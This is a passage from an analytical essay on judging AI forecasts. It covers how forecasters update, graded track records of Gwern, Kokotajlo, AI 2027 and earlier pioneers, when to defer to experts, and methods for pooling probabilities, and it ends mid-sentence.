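Some of that delay may come from the passing of time. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't already arrived. Her median arrival date is always about six and a half years away, so it moves a year later every year, even if she learns nothing except that AGI isn't here. For the same reason, a date that stays fixed, as the researchers' date did from 2016 to 2022, is usually a sign that forecasters have come to expect somewhat faster progress.

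The *AI 2027* team moved its dates later after publishing the scenario in April 2025, then earlier again in 2026. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes the latest change as slight. The team's model predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI system so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version relied on METR's time horizons to predict that date. The team has since changed the method, so a new date may come from better modelling as well as from new events.

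Having moved in both directions is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that either move was the right size.

### LEAP's first revision

The LEAP panel allows a cleaner comparison because the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people the same question twice. The question was how much AI will have affected society by 2040, and panellists gave a probability to each level of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

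Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved about twice as far and closed roughly half of their gap with the experts. The general public's average hardly moved, rising from 7.18 to 7.25.

Individual answers changed much more than the averages. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their answer by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level. The average squared change was therefore at least 0.26.

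Augenblick and Rabin's rule also works for expected values like these, with variance in place of p(1 − p). The experts' probabilities for each level imply a total variance of roughly 1.3. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between people and half to each person's own uncertainty. If that holds for this question, a typical panellist has a variance of about 0.65, and she should expect her squared movement between 2025 and 2040 to total the same amount. The panel's squared movement reached at least 40% of that total in nine months.

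It is more likely that many panellists had no precise view about 2040, and gave a somewhat different answer the second time, than that those nine months resolved a great deal of the uncertainty. Such random variation mostly cancels out in the average, so the rise of 0.20 among experts probably reflects a real change of opinion. But we can't tell whether 0.20 was enough, because nobody asked the panellists what they had expected to see by then.

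The same survey produced the panel's widely quoted dates for AGI, 2050 for the median expert and 2047 for the median superforecaster. The institute gives no earlier figures, so these dates can't show whether the panel changed its forecast. They also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Taking that into account, the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% somewhere between those years.

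### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

Another of the panel's results shows that a published forecast can easily differ from what the forecasters believe. In November 2025 the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the survey had instead asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of what had happened.

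A predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose a panellist expects that 85% of her colleagues would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and that 20% would choose it even if it weren't. If she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, the share she should expect is:

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%

An answer of 23% from this panellist would mean that she gives rapid progress only about a 5% chance, or a 23% chance if she instead expected her colleagues to agree unanimously and correctly. The published figure fits either belief. At least one panellist said he had misread the question, and others may have too.

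The institute chose the wording so that it could score the forecasts. In 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. The institute accepted the criticism of its reporting but maintained that the error did not greatly affect its overall findings. The paper now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post announcing the panel, thanked the institute for correcting the post as well.

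Critics also objected that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours. Panellists who expected less had no lower option to choose. One of the paper's authors replied that the wording "best matching" covers worlds slower than the slow scenario, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario's level.

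If the institute repeats this question, a change in the answers could mean that panellists expect faster progress, or only that they expect their colleagues to vote differently. The change would be a poor measure of updating unless the institute also asked panellists directly for the probability of each scenario.

### What these series can show about under-reaction

Published dates show which way opinion has moved and roughly when, but they are a poor test of whether it moved far enough. Most are medians, and a rational forecaster can expect her median to move in one direction on average, though she can't expect this of her probabilities. Suppose she gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2050, so her median is 2030. She is about to get news that is equally likely to raise the 60% to 80% or lower it to 40%. Her median will then either stay at 2030 or jump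 to 2050, even though the expected change in her probabilities is zero.

A forecaster should expect her revisions towards earlier and later dates to balance, but Augenblick and Rabin prove that no sequence of expected dates, however erratic, can show that she is irrational unless we also know how uncertain she was. A 13-year shift is large for someone who was sure of the date to within five years, but small for someone whose interval covered a century.

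Probabilities for a fixed year are better, though even these can mislead before the question resolves. Suppose someone raises her probability of AGI by 2040 from 10% to 50% in steps of five points. Her movement is 0.02 while her uncertainty has grown by 0.16, so she seems to be moving too much. If she continues in the same steps to 100% and AGI arrives, her total movement is 0.045, half of the 0.09 she should have expected at the start, so she now seems to have moved too little, even though she updated the same way throughout.

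A long run of revisions in one direction is more suspicious, but a single forecaster's run proves little. A rational forecaster who starts at 10% can have up to a one-in-five chance of later reaching 50%. The evidence would be stronger if many forecasters who relied on different information had all drifted the same way. But AI forecasters read the same news and one another's forecasts, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

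A forecaster can test herself more quickly on questions that resolve within a year, such as whether any model will pass a certain score by December. She can write down a probability for each question every month and add up the movement once the answers are known. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only when the total movement is at least 3. A question that starts at 50% adds 0.25 on average, so she needs about a dozen such questions, and more if several depend on the same new model.

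## Minority predictions that came true and those that failed

A forecaster can also learn from other people's records, especially those of the few who disagreed with almost everyone and were right. To find out what those people did differently, she has to compare them with people who made equally bold predictions and were wrong.

### The scaling hypothesis

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), 117 times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text, yet it could learn new tasks from a few examples. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the writer Gwern argued that simple networks would keep becoming more intelligent as developers gave them more computation and data, without anyone having to design intelligence piece by piece.

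Gwern explained why predicting text should lead to reasoning. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits of information to get each character right. Learning how common each letter is lowers this to about 5 bits, and learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4. Later gains are much smaller but take more understanding. A model that always chose correctly between "he" and "she" would save less than 0.02 bits per character compared with one that guessed. People need about 0.7 bits. Gwern reasoned that the last part of the gap between models and people must consist of logic, common sense and insight into other people's motives, because a model that close to human performance has already learned everything easier.

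He also had a measured trend. OpenAI's results fitted this formula, where C is the computation used in training:

prediction error = 2.57 × C^−0.048

Every tenfold increase in computation therefore lowers the error by about 10%. GPT-3's error was 1.73 (on a different scale from the bits above), and a model trained with a thousand times as much computation would reach 1.24.

According to Gwern, most researchers believed that abilities like GPT-3's required complicated designs, and many found the cost of further scaling absurd. The better objections he listed were that the necessary text might not exist, that the models might have to be impossibly large, or that they might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. Gwern had once been highly sceptical himself, and had expected the gains to start fading at around 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 exceeded that size, and the gains had not faded.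 This was good evidence that scaling had not yet failed, but weaker evidence that it would not fail later.

The essay gave few dates. Gwern knew of nobody who had made a numerical forecast of when GPT-3's abilities would appear, or who could say which abilities a lower error would bring next. He relied for a rough timetable on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1998 that enough computing power to rival a human would become affordable in the 2020s.

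Gwern correctly predicted that larger models would keep improving. The strongest version of his hypothesis, that scale is almost all that matters, is harder to judge because developers have since changed how they train models and how long they let models compute before answering.

Gwern was wrong about how other companies would react to GPT-3. He thought it was unlikely to start an arms race because Google's two AI laboratories didn't believe in scaling. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he reported that both were prioritising scaling and that several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3. He then predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, and its rivals followed. Gwern has since marked that prediction as his most important wrong one.

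### A history of the future, written in 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, the month the Hypermind contest opened. He wrote the most plausible account of 2022 he could think of, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued this way to 2026. He based his estimates of falling costs largely on Ajeya Cotra's work, but expected costs to fall about 50% faster in the near term.

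To forecast the technology, he asked at each stage what developers would obviously try next. Models that predict text could become chatbots. Chatbots could write notes to themselves while working on a problem, and then several models could work together and check one another's results. He called such groups "bureaucracies", and people now call them agent frameworks.

Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, interviewed him about how the predictions had turned out:

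| Year in the essay | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Revenue is high enough to recover training costs within about a year | Broadly right |
| 2024 | New factories start to end the chip shortage | Wrong; the shortage got worse |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | Right, but the controls came in 2022 |
| 2024–26 | AI propaganda helps to split the internet into ideological territories | Mostly wrong |
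| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts, which leads to useful agents | A good Diplomacy system came in 2022; useful agents came from other training |
| 2025 | Developers make models run longer instead of making them bigger | Right |
| 2026 | AI assistants become useful, without faster economic growth | Right so far |

Kokotajlo thinks he was lucky to get so many of the years right. He had concentrated on imagining the technology, and like Gwern he was worse at predicting what governments, companies and voters would do with it. The propaganda story was plausible in 2021, when many technology companies seemed to him to openly favour the left, but some of them later changed sides.

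*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of the essay's claims about 2022 to 2024. It rated 19 as right, 9 as partly right or ambiguous, and 7 as wrong. The share rated fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The grader, an outside reader, spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and some claims were as vague as "the hype is building".

Kokotajlo scores 67% if each partly right claim earns half a point. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions for the following year, scores 57% on 69 predictions under the same rule. Kokotajlo's result is impressive because he was predicting up to three years ahead, but the two sets of claims differ in difficulty and had different graders.

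Kokotajlo gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a log score. The mistakes alone don't count for much, because if each of the 35 claims independently had a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be only 2.5%. Kokotajlo wrote that he expected events to diverge quickly from his story. He challenged anyone who held this against him to produce an equally detailed and more accurate story that they had written in 2021.

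### AI 2027

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company uses AI to speed up its own AI research. The company fully automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans) by the end of that year. Unlike most predictions of this kind, the scenario includes many dated figures.

In a comment on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, one author put the scenario at roughly his 80th percentile for speed, so slower progress would be consistent with his own forecast.

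In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, graded the first year. They estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, so that 1 means exactly on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. In the simplest case:

pace = time to reach a level in the scenario / time to reach it in reality

In the scenario, leading AI companies were worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, or at roughly one-third of the scenario's pace.

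| Quantity | *AI 2027* | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18bn | about $20bn |
| $500bn valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Pace of 1 | Pace of 1.04 or 0.66, depending on the baseline |

Overall, they estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They first combined the predictions within each category, such as computation, and then combined the categories, which gave results from 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the LessWrong version of the post, explains that they rejected those higher figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computation, which they consider less informative than direct measures of what AI can do.

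Averaging over categories instead of individual predictions can easily change the result. Suppose seven predictions about computation were on pace and eight others, spread across four more categories, were at half pace. The average prediction would be at 73% of the predicted pace, but the average category would be at only 60%.

In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added that, based on newer data, the pace was about 75%. This estimate is preliminary, and it matches the earlier mean of 75% only by coincidence. Todd's estimate of 70–90% is similar.

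The scenario's fastest year, in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence, runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. If progress moves at 65% of the scenario's pace, dividing both figures by 0.65 gives a period from late 2027 to mid-2029, as the authors report. Dividing by 0.75 gives August 2027 to the end of 2028. The authors also expect computation and staff to grow more slowly in future. Allowing for that at the 65% pace, they estimate a period from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

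All of these dates assume that the rest of the story will be as accurate as its first year, which is doubtful because 2025 was the easy part to predict. The 2021 essay covered the move from text prediction to agents, while *AI 2027* also depends on large groups of agents working together, models that keep learning while in use, new designs, and AI research that speeds itself up. Kokotajlo agrees that these developments may make the rest harder to predict.

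### Why the grading needed outsiders

Lifland and Kokotajlo were fairly hard on themselves. They published their data and chose a way of averaging the results that made the scenario look less accurate. But they still had to make decisions that someone without a stake in the result might have made differently.

One concerned the time horizon. Because of an error, the graph they published in April 2025 showed the wrong curve. Actual progress was at 66% of the pace predicted by that curve, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of their model that leads to automated coding in March 2027. The second comparison tests the model they meant to publish, but readers in 2025 saw the first curve.

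Another prediction concerned how much AI speeds up AI research. Nobody measures this directly, so the authors compared their old estimate with their new one. One of the graders explained in a reply at Second Thoughts that the low score came mostly from a change of mind about how large the speedup was, rather than how fast it was growing.

They also graded the story's descriptions and found most of them on pace. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog asked why claims about "Agent-1", the scenario's model for late 2025, counted as mostly correct. The forecasters' own graph gave Agent-1 an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month of work, and no model at the time came close to that. They had graded the story's description of how Agent-1 was used, which was a much easier test.

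*AI 2027 Tracker*, run by an AI consultant with no connection to the scenario's authors, follows 53 of the predictions. In April 2026, it listed 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, and 22 as still emerging or not yet testable. The consultant concludes that most predictions about capabilities are late, while several about security risks came true early. For instance, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities by itself, about a year before a model in the scenario could do this.

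This check is useful but only partly independent, because the tracker uses the authors' own grading as one of its reference points. Naam's more independent comparison, which used companies' internal data, was much less favourable. A better procedure would be to fix the measures, the baseline and the averaging rule when publishing a scenario, and to let someone else apply them.

### Predictions that ran too fast

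Several founders of AI research made bolder predictions than Kokotajlo and were wrong by decades. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes Herbert Simon, who won the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, as writing in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. It also quotes Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, as predicting in 1967 that researchers would largely solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation, and in 1970 that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years.

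Simon and Minsky both gave dates, but the quoted sentences include no mechanism or intermediate steps. The two men did have a theory. They were pioneers of symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for reasoning, and they expected it to keep working on harder problems, but it didn't. Intermediate steps would have helped their readers more than a longer explanation, because readers could have used a prediction of what machines should be able to do by 1970 to see within five years that Simon's schedule was wrong.

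In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell made one such prediction, writing that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39. By 1968 the best programs were still below master level, so it was already clear that the field was far behind Simon's expectations. Minsky made his boldest prediction two years later.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, advised people to stop training radiologists because he thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. He gave a date and named a technology that was improving quickly at recognising images, but in that statement he didn't explain how better image recognition would reduce the need for doctors.

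AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Hinton's prediction as missed, because the number of US radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023 and there is still a shortage. That is strong evidence against his advice, but weaker evidence about his forecast that software would do better than radiologists, because headcounts don't measure accuracy. Hinton could have been right about some kinds of scan and still wrong about jobs.

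### Sceptical predictions

Gwern complained that critics of deep learning rarely gave numbers that later events could refute. He recalled that from 2014 to 2016 eminent people said the field's methods had fundamental flaws and that enthusiasm might end in an "AI winter", but he gave no dated forecasts from them, so their record cannot be scored.

A more specific sceptical forecast appeared after GPT-3. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* accepted that people would make wonderful things with bigger models. But it predicted that these models wouldn't be "smart" in any way GPT-3 wasn't, that they would stay weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and that little would come of such reasoning. It responded directly to the argument that Gwern and others had made.

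The last part of the forecast failed badly, as AI systems' later results on MATH and in the Mathematical Olympiad show. One could defend the forecast by saying that these systems had extra training and were not just larger. There is no clear way to settle that argument, because the forecast named no date or test.

The best example of a correct sceptical prediction about a specific year comes from Kokotajlo, an AI enthusiast. He wrote in 2021 that even in 2026, with useful assistants and a booming stock market, AI would not have accelerated world economic growth, just as the internet had not.

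Sceptics have started to write predictions that others can check. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) says that by the end of 2027 AI will not outperform most AI researchers or programmers, and will have taken large numbers of jobs in only a few fields. It also rejects the claim in *AI 2027* that by July 2027 AI will make it possible to produce a game of 2025 quality in a month. These predictions aren't due yet. The *AI 2027* author who commented on them agreed with most of them as a median forecast, so the two sides disagree less about 2027 than their titles suggest.

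### Why one success proves little

A forecaster whose bold prediction comes true may have been one of many people with unusual views, some of whom were bound to be right, though people naturally assume that she understood something others had missed.

Take 200 such people. Ten have a sound model of AI progress, and their bold predictions come true 60% of the time. The other 190 are right 10% of the time. If each makes one prediction, on average 6 of the sound forecasters are right and so are 19 of the others:

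chance that a forecaster who was right has a sound model = 6 / (6 + 19) = 24%

So even though the sound forecasters are six times as likely to be right, three-quarters of the people with a success to their name were lucky. A second success changes this a great deal:

| Record | Sound forecasters with it | Others with it | Chance of a sound model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hit | 6 | 19 | 24% |
| Two independent hits | 3.6 | 1.9 | 65% |
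| A hit, then a miss | 2.4 | 17.1 | 12% |
| At least one hit in five attempts | 9.9 | 77.8 | 11% |

The last row is closest to how people become famous for a prediction. Someone makes several, and everyone remembers the one that came true.

Moravec and Eliezer Yudkowsky are real examples of forecasters with mixed records. Gwern praised Moravec's 1998 forecast, but in 1988 Moravec had expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. AI Forecast Ledger credits Yudkowsky with a hit for betting that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists two misses, one from 1996, which it dates to 2021, and one from 2001, when he expected an AI to start improving itself out of control between 2005 and 2020. In the example with 200 people, one hit and two misses would leave only a 6% chance of a sound model. That is too harsh on Yudkowsky,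 since his early forecasts concerned a different question and people can improve, but the estimate depends heavily on which predictions one counts.

Most failed predictions are forgotten. *2025 in AI predictions* includes one from a social media user who expected an AI to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test, by the end of 2025. The best score it lists is 37.2%. If an AI had scored 75%, people might now be quoting that user as an authority.

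The 65% figure also assumes that the two hits are independent. Suppose the first hit came from unexpectedly fast progress in language models, and that this progress also made the second hit likely, with an 80% chance for forecasters with a sound model and 50% for the others. The second hit then raises the chance that a forecaster has a sound model only from 24% to 34%. Most of Kokotajlo's 19 correct claims depend on the same few developments, and some were easy, so it would be a serious mistake to count them as 19 independent successes. Counting them as two or three seems more reasonable.

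Nobody knows how many people with unusual views on AI have a sound model. If only two of the 200 did, someone with two independent hits would have a 27% chance of being one of them, instead of 65%. Kokotajlo told Collier that people who were too optimistic about AI are a clear minority compared with those who wrongly dismissed it. He may be right, but he was speaking from memory. Existing collections can't settle the question either, because The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions contains failures and Gwern wrote his essay to celebrate people who were right. A proper count would have to start from a list made before anyone knew the results.

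### Features worth looking for

Forecasters usually have to judge minority predictions before they resolve, so it would help to know whether the ones that came true looked different in advance from those that failed.

| Prediction | Mechanism | Date | Intermediate steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | None in the quoted sentence | 1985 | None | Failed |
| Minsky, 1970 | None in the quoted sentence | 1973–78 | None | Failed |
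| Hinton, 2016 | Names deep learning | 2021 | None | Wrong about the need for radiologists |
| Gwern, 2020 | Detailed | Rough | Few | Right about scaling, wrong about rivals |
| *larger language models may disappoint you* | Argued | None | None | Too low on reasoning |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Detailed | Every year | Many | About half fully right |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Detailed | Many | Many | 65–75% of the pace so far; main claims open |

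Stating the mechanism behind a forecast is useful because others can check whether it still holds. Gwern's forecast depended on prediction error continuing to fall as models grew, so a reader who doubted him could have watched for it to level off. Readers of Hinton's statement could watch only the number of radiologists.

We can't use a prediction about 2035 to judge a forecaster until then, but we can test her sooner if she also makes dated predictions about the years in between. In the example above, if she makes two bold, independent predictions for next year and both come true, the chance that she has a sound model rises from 5% to 65%. Correct predictions of what everyone already expects don't raise that chance.

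The forecaster should also say which results would show that she is wrong. If a prediction fits every possible outcome, its likelihood ratio is 1, so its success is not evidence for her view. Gwern asked people who were certain that AGI was decades away which task or number would change their minds. Enthusiasts should answer the same question. Lifland and Kokotajlo have named the measures they are following, but they warn that these probably won't show by the end of 2026 whether the fast part of their scenario will begin in 2027.

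The cases hardly support judging forecasters by whether they reply to the strongest objection, though this test also seems sensible because such a reply shows that the forecaster has looked for ways to be wrong. Gwern replied to the strongest objection well, but so did the sceptic who answered him, and Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is mostly a story with few replies to anyone.

Other cases count against the whole list. Cotra's report on biological anchors gave a mechanism and numbers and openly discussed its weak points, but its estimate of algorithmic progress was far too low. Moravec's 1988 forecast had a mechanism and a date, but computers became as fast as he expected without becoming as capable. A failed forecast in *2025 in AI predictions* had a mechanism, a date and a clear test. It predicted that a particular method of continuous learning would produce a small model as good as GPT-4 within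 six months.

Seven famous predictions are also far too few to show which features go with accuracy. If a feature unrelated to accuracy appears in three of the seven at random, there is a 1 in 35 chance that those three are the ones that did best. Someone who reads old predictions looking for differences can easily think of 35 features. The list is useful mainly because each feature makes errors easier to find, which would be true even if forecasters with these features were no more accurate than others.

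If a feature were twice as common among sound forecasters as among others, finding it in someone with one success would raise the chance that she is sound from 24% to 39%. Nobody has measured such a ratio. Measuring it would require collecting many bold predictions now, recording their features and grading them all later.

### Motives

Leaders of AI companies need investors, staff and customers, and all three are easier to attract if powerful AI seems close. AI Forecast Ledger lists failed predictions by Dario Amodei of Anthropic (that AI would write 90% of code by 2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI (that agents would join the workforce that year) and Elon Musk (that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025). These verdicts depend partly on how the predictions were worded. *AI 2027* made a claim rather like Altman's, that AI systems in 2025 would work more like employees, and Lifland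 and Kokotajlo judged it fairly accurate. Todd also takes a milder view than the ledger's, that the leaders were only a little too optimistic.

Gwern thought AI experts cared mostly about remaining respectable and calming the public, and would make the same public statements whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true. If so, their statements were not evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1). But Gwern offered no evidence about what the experts privately believed, and some of them surely doubted scaling for the reasons he had listed himself. A critic known for doubting AI, or an author known for a fast scenario, also has a reputation to protect.

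The same calculation works for company leaders. Suppose a chief executive would announce that AGI is near with 95% probability if it is, and 80% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.19, so someone who thought there was a 10% chance that AGI was near should move to just under 12%, and ignoring the announcement would be almost as good. If the same executive said that AGI was further away than people think, the ratio would be 0.25 (5% to 20%), and the 10% estimate should fall below 3%.

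People's actions at their own expense are usually better evidence of their beliefs than their announcements. OpenAI's large spending on GPT-3 was evidence that its leaders believed in scaling, but it was weaker evidence than it seemed because, as Gwern pointed out, OpenAI couldn't have beaten DeepMind with DeepMind's methods and so had little to lose by betting on scaling.

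## How much weight to give a minority view

Suppose most forecasters give an event a 10% chance of happening in the next year, and one forecaster gives it 60%, with a detailed argument that includes a mechanism, dates and intermediate steps. A reader who isn't an expert still has to decide on her own probability.

Some people would tell her to stay close to 10%, because informed opinion is more reliable than her judgment of one argument. Others would tell her to judge the argument herself if she knows the experts' methods or incentives are bad. She can also give both forecasts some weight and change the weights as results come in.

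### The case for deferring

Gregory Lewis argues for almost complete deference in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017). He imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they noticed about one. Adam still gives an 80% chance that it is an oak, and Beatrice gives 40%. An outsider who knows only this should say 60%, because he has no reason to favour either.

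Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too. Adam finds his own reasons more convincing, but he already used them to reach 80%. If he uses them again to decide that Beatrice is wrong, he counts them twice.

Philosophers call people who are equally likely to be right about a question epistemic peers. Conciliationism is the view that peers who disagree should move towards each other's opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses several positions, including the equal weight view, on which a peer's opinion counts as much as one's own. On the steadfast view, a person may keep her opinion despite the disagreement. On the total evidence view, what she should believe depends on both the disagreement and the original evidence.

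Averaging forecasts reduces error. If ten people make independent errors of similar size, the error of their average is typically about a third of one person's. AI forecasters' errors are correlated, though. If the correlation between each pair is 0.5, ten forecasts are equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. Averaging those ten reduces the error by 26%, and averaging a thousand reduces it by 29%. The median forecast in the XPT was still more accurate than a typical participant's.

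Deferring to other forecasters still gives the minority view some weight. If nine of ten equally good forecasters say 10% and the tenth says 60%, their average is 15%. Lewis would move further towards the views of people who know more, and compares a layperson's view to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock.

Someone who wants to overrule the experts has to answer Lewis's question, "How are you better?" Showing that experts have forecast badly isn't enough, since the critic may have no better record. For example, AI researchers often predicted the dates of milestones badly, but a reader who has never written down a forecast can't claim to have beaten them. If she thinks she knows something they don't, Lewis advises her to estimate what they would believe if they knew it too.

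Lewis is also unimpressed by people with a reputation for being right against the majority. He compares them to venture capitalists because their bold guesses succeed more often than chance would predict but still usually fail. When such a person attacks a consensus, Lewis thinks others should become less confident in it without adopting the opposite view.

### Whom to defer to

Few philosophers accept a view as strong as Lewis's, so someone who defers to philosophers about disagreement would have to defer less. Lewis exempts the rule itself, admits that the exemption is inelegant, and replies that many theories run into trouble when applied to themselves. *More hope for conciliationism* defends conciliationism by separating its claims about peers from more general claims about evidence of one's own reliability. The puzzle matters little to a forecaster, who can test a rule for weighting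 other people's views by scoring the forecasts it produces.

Choosing which experts to defer to is a much bigger problem in forecasting AI. Lewis discusses someone in the early 1940s who wonders whether explosives could soon become thousands of times more powerful. Explosives experts would generally have said no, and the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. For AI, the candidates include machine-learning researchers, superforecasters, economists and employees of AI companies. A person who defers to experts can get very different forecast dates depending on which of these groups she chooses.

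Lewis suggests checking whether members of one group move towards the other after hearing its arguments. In the XPT, neither group persuaded the other much. In the LEAP panel, superforecasters closed about half of their gap with the experts on AI's effects by 2040, which slightly favours the experts. But they may have been reacting to the same news rather than to the experts' views.

Deferring to experts is also slow, because a person who defers responds to new evidence only after the experts have absorbed it. Anyone who deferred to the surveys of AI researchers would hardly have changed their forecast dates between 2016 and 2022, despite the progress of language models. Lewis accepts this delay because he thinks deference more often saves people from mistaken enthusiasms.

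### The case for judging the arguments directly

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people should first ask whether anyone would have corrected the experts if they were wrong. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (Yudkowsky, 2017), he starts with the example of heavily traded shares. Thousands of skilled people look for errors in the prices of these shares, and anyone who finds one can make money by trading, which also corrects the price. An amateur who thinks he has found an obvious mistake should therefore assume he is wrong.

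The Bank of Japan was in a different position. Yudkowsky, who was not an economist, believed it was creating too little money. Its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, and an outsider who spotted their mistake could neither profit from it nor correct it. A costly error could therefore last for years even though many people knew about it. When the bank changed its policy in 2013, the economy, which had been shrinking, grew by 2.3%.

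Yudkowsky calls this example cherry-picked, and it only partly supports him. One year's growth can have many causes. He was also choosing between groups of economists rather than opposing the whole profession as a lone amateur, and Nobel laureates had made the same criticism.

His argument applies fairly well to AI forecasts. Researchers who answer a survey earn nothing for being right, and nobody can profit by correcting the survey's median. Hypermind paid for accuracy, but $5,000 per question attracts much less effort than the stock market does. The consensus on when AI will reach some distant milestone could easily stay wrong for years.

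But we can't infer from experts' bad incentives which way they are wrong, or that a particular critic is right. A consensus date of 2047 that nobody has a reason to correct could be too early or too late, and the critic may have worse incentives than the experts. The argument helps only someone who can recognise where experts fail. In *Living in an inadequate world*, another chapter of the book, Yudkowsky warns that a sloppy reasoner will find broken institutions everywhere.

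Yudkowsky also objects that deference ignores information. Someone who has practised calibration and kept score has better evidence of her reliability than the mere fact that another person disagrees with her, and she should use it. This is his best point, and Lewis can accept most of it, because such a person is no longer just a peer. Lewis and Yudkowsky still disagree about how well people judge their own reliability. Yudkowsky's record on AI shows why this is hard to do, since he reports in *Inadequate Equilibria* that he lost money to a friend who had bet that AI would improve faster on certain measures than Yudkowsky expected.

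Neither the experts nor their critics have a track record of forecasting AGI, so both positions have less support than they would in medicine or the stock market. It makes more sense to give each view a weight and adjust the weights as results come in.

### Two ways to combine forecasts

A linear pool is a weighted average of probabilities. A logarithmic pool is a weighted average of log-odds, which someone then converts back to a probability. For two forecasts p₁ and p₂ with weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1:

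linear pool = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

log-odds of the logarithmic pool = w₁ × ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + w₂ × ln(p₂/(1 − p₂))

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets the weights as how much one trusts each expert. Suppose the reader gives a weight of 0.8 to the consensus forecast of 10% and 0.2 to the minority forecast of 60%. The weighted average of the probabilities, called the linear pool, is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. The weighted average of the log-odds, −2.20 and 0.41, is −1.68, which corresponds to about 16%.

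The two methods give very different answers when one forecast is close to zero:

| Consensus (weight 0.8) | Minority (weight 0.2) | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 20% | 16% |
| 1% | 60% | 13% | 2.7% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 12% | 0.4% |

As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, logarithmic pooling gives a lot of weight to experts who call something very unlikely. A single forecast of exactly zero would make the pooled forecast zero, whatever the other forecasts are. Giving these experts so much weight is sensible if they know of an obstacle, such as a physical limit, but not if they failed to imagine how the event could happen, as the Hypermind forecasters did with the MATH result of June 2022.

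The right formula depends on why the forecasts differ, as Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) show in *Every pooling rule has its world*. Linear pooling is correct when one of several accounts of the situation applies and nobody knows which. Averaging log-odds is correct when the forecasters repeat the same evidence. If instead they have independent evidence and started from the same prior probability π, their odds should be multiplied and the prior counted only once:

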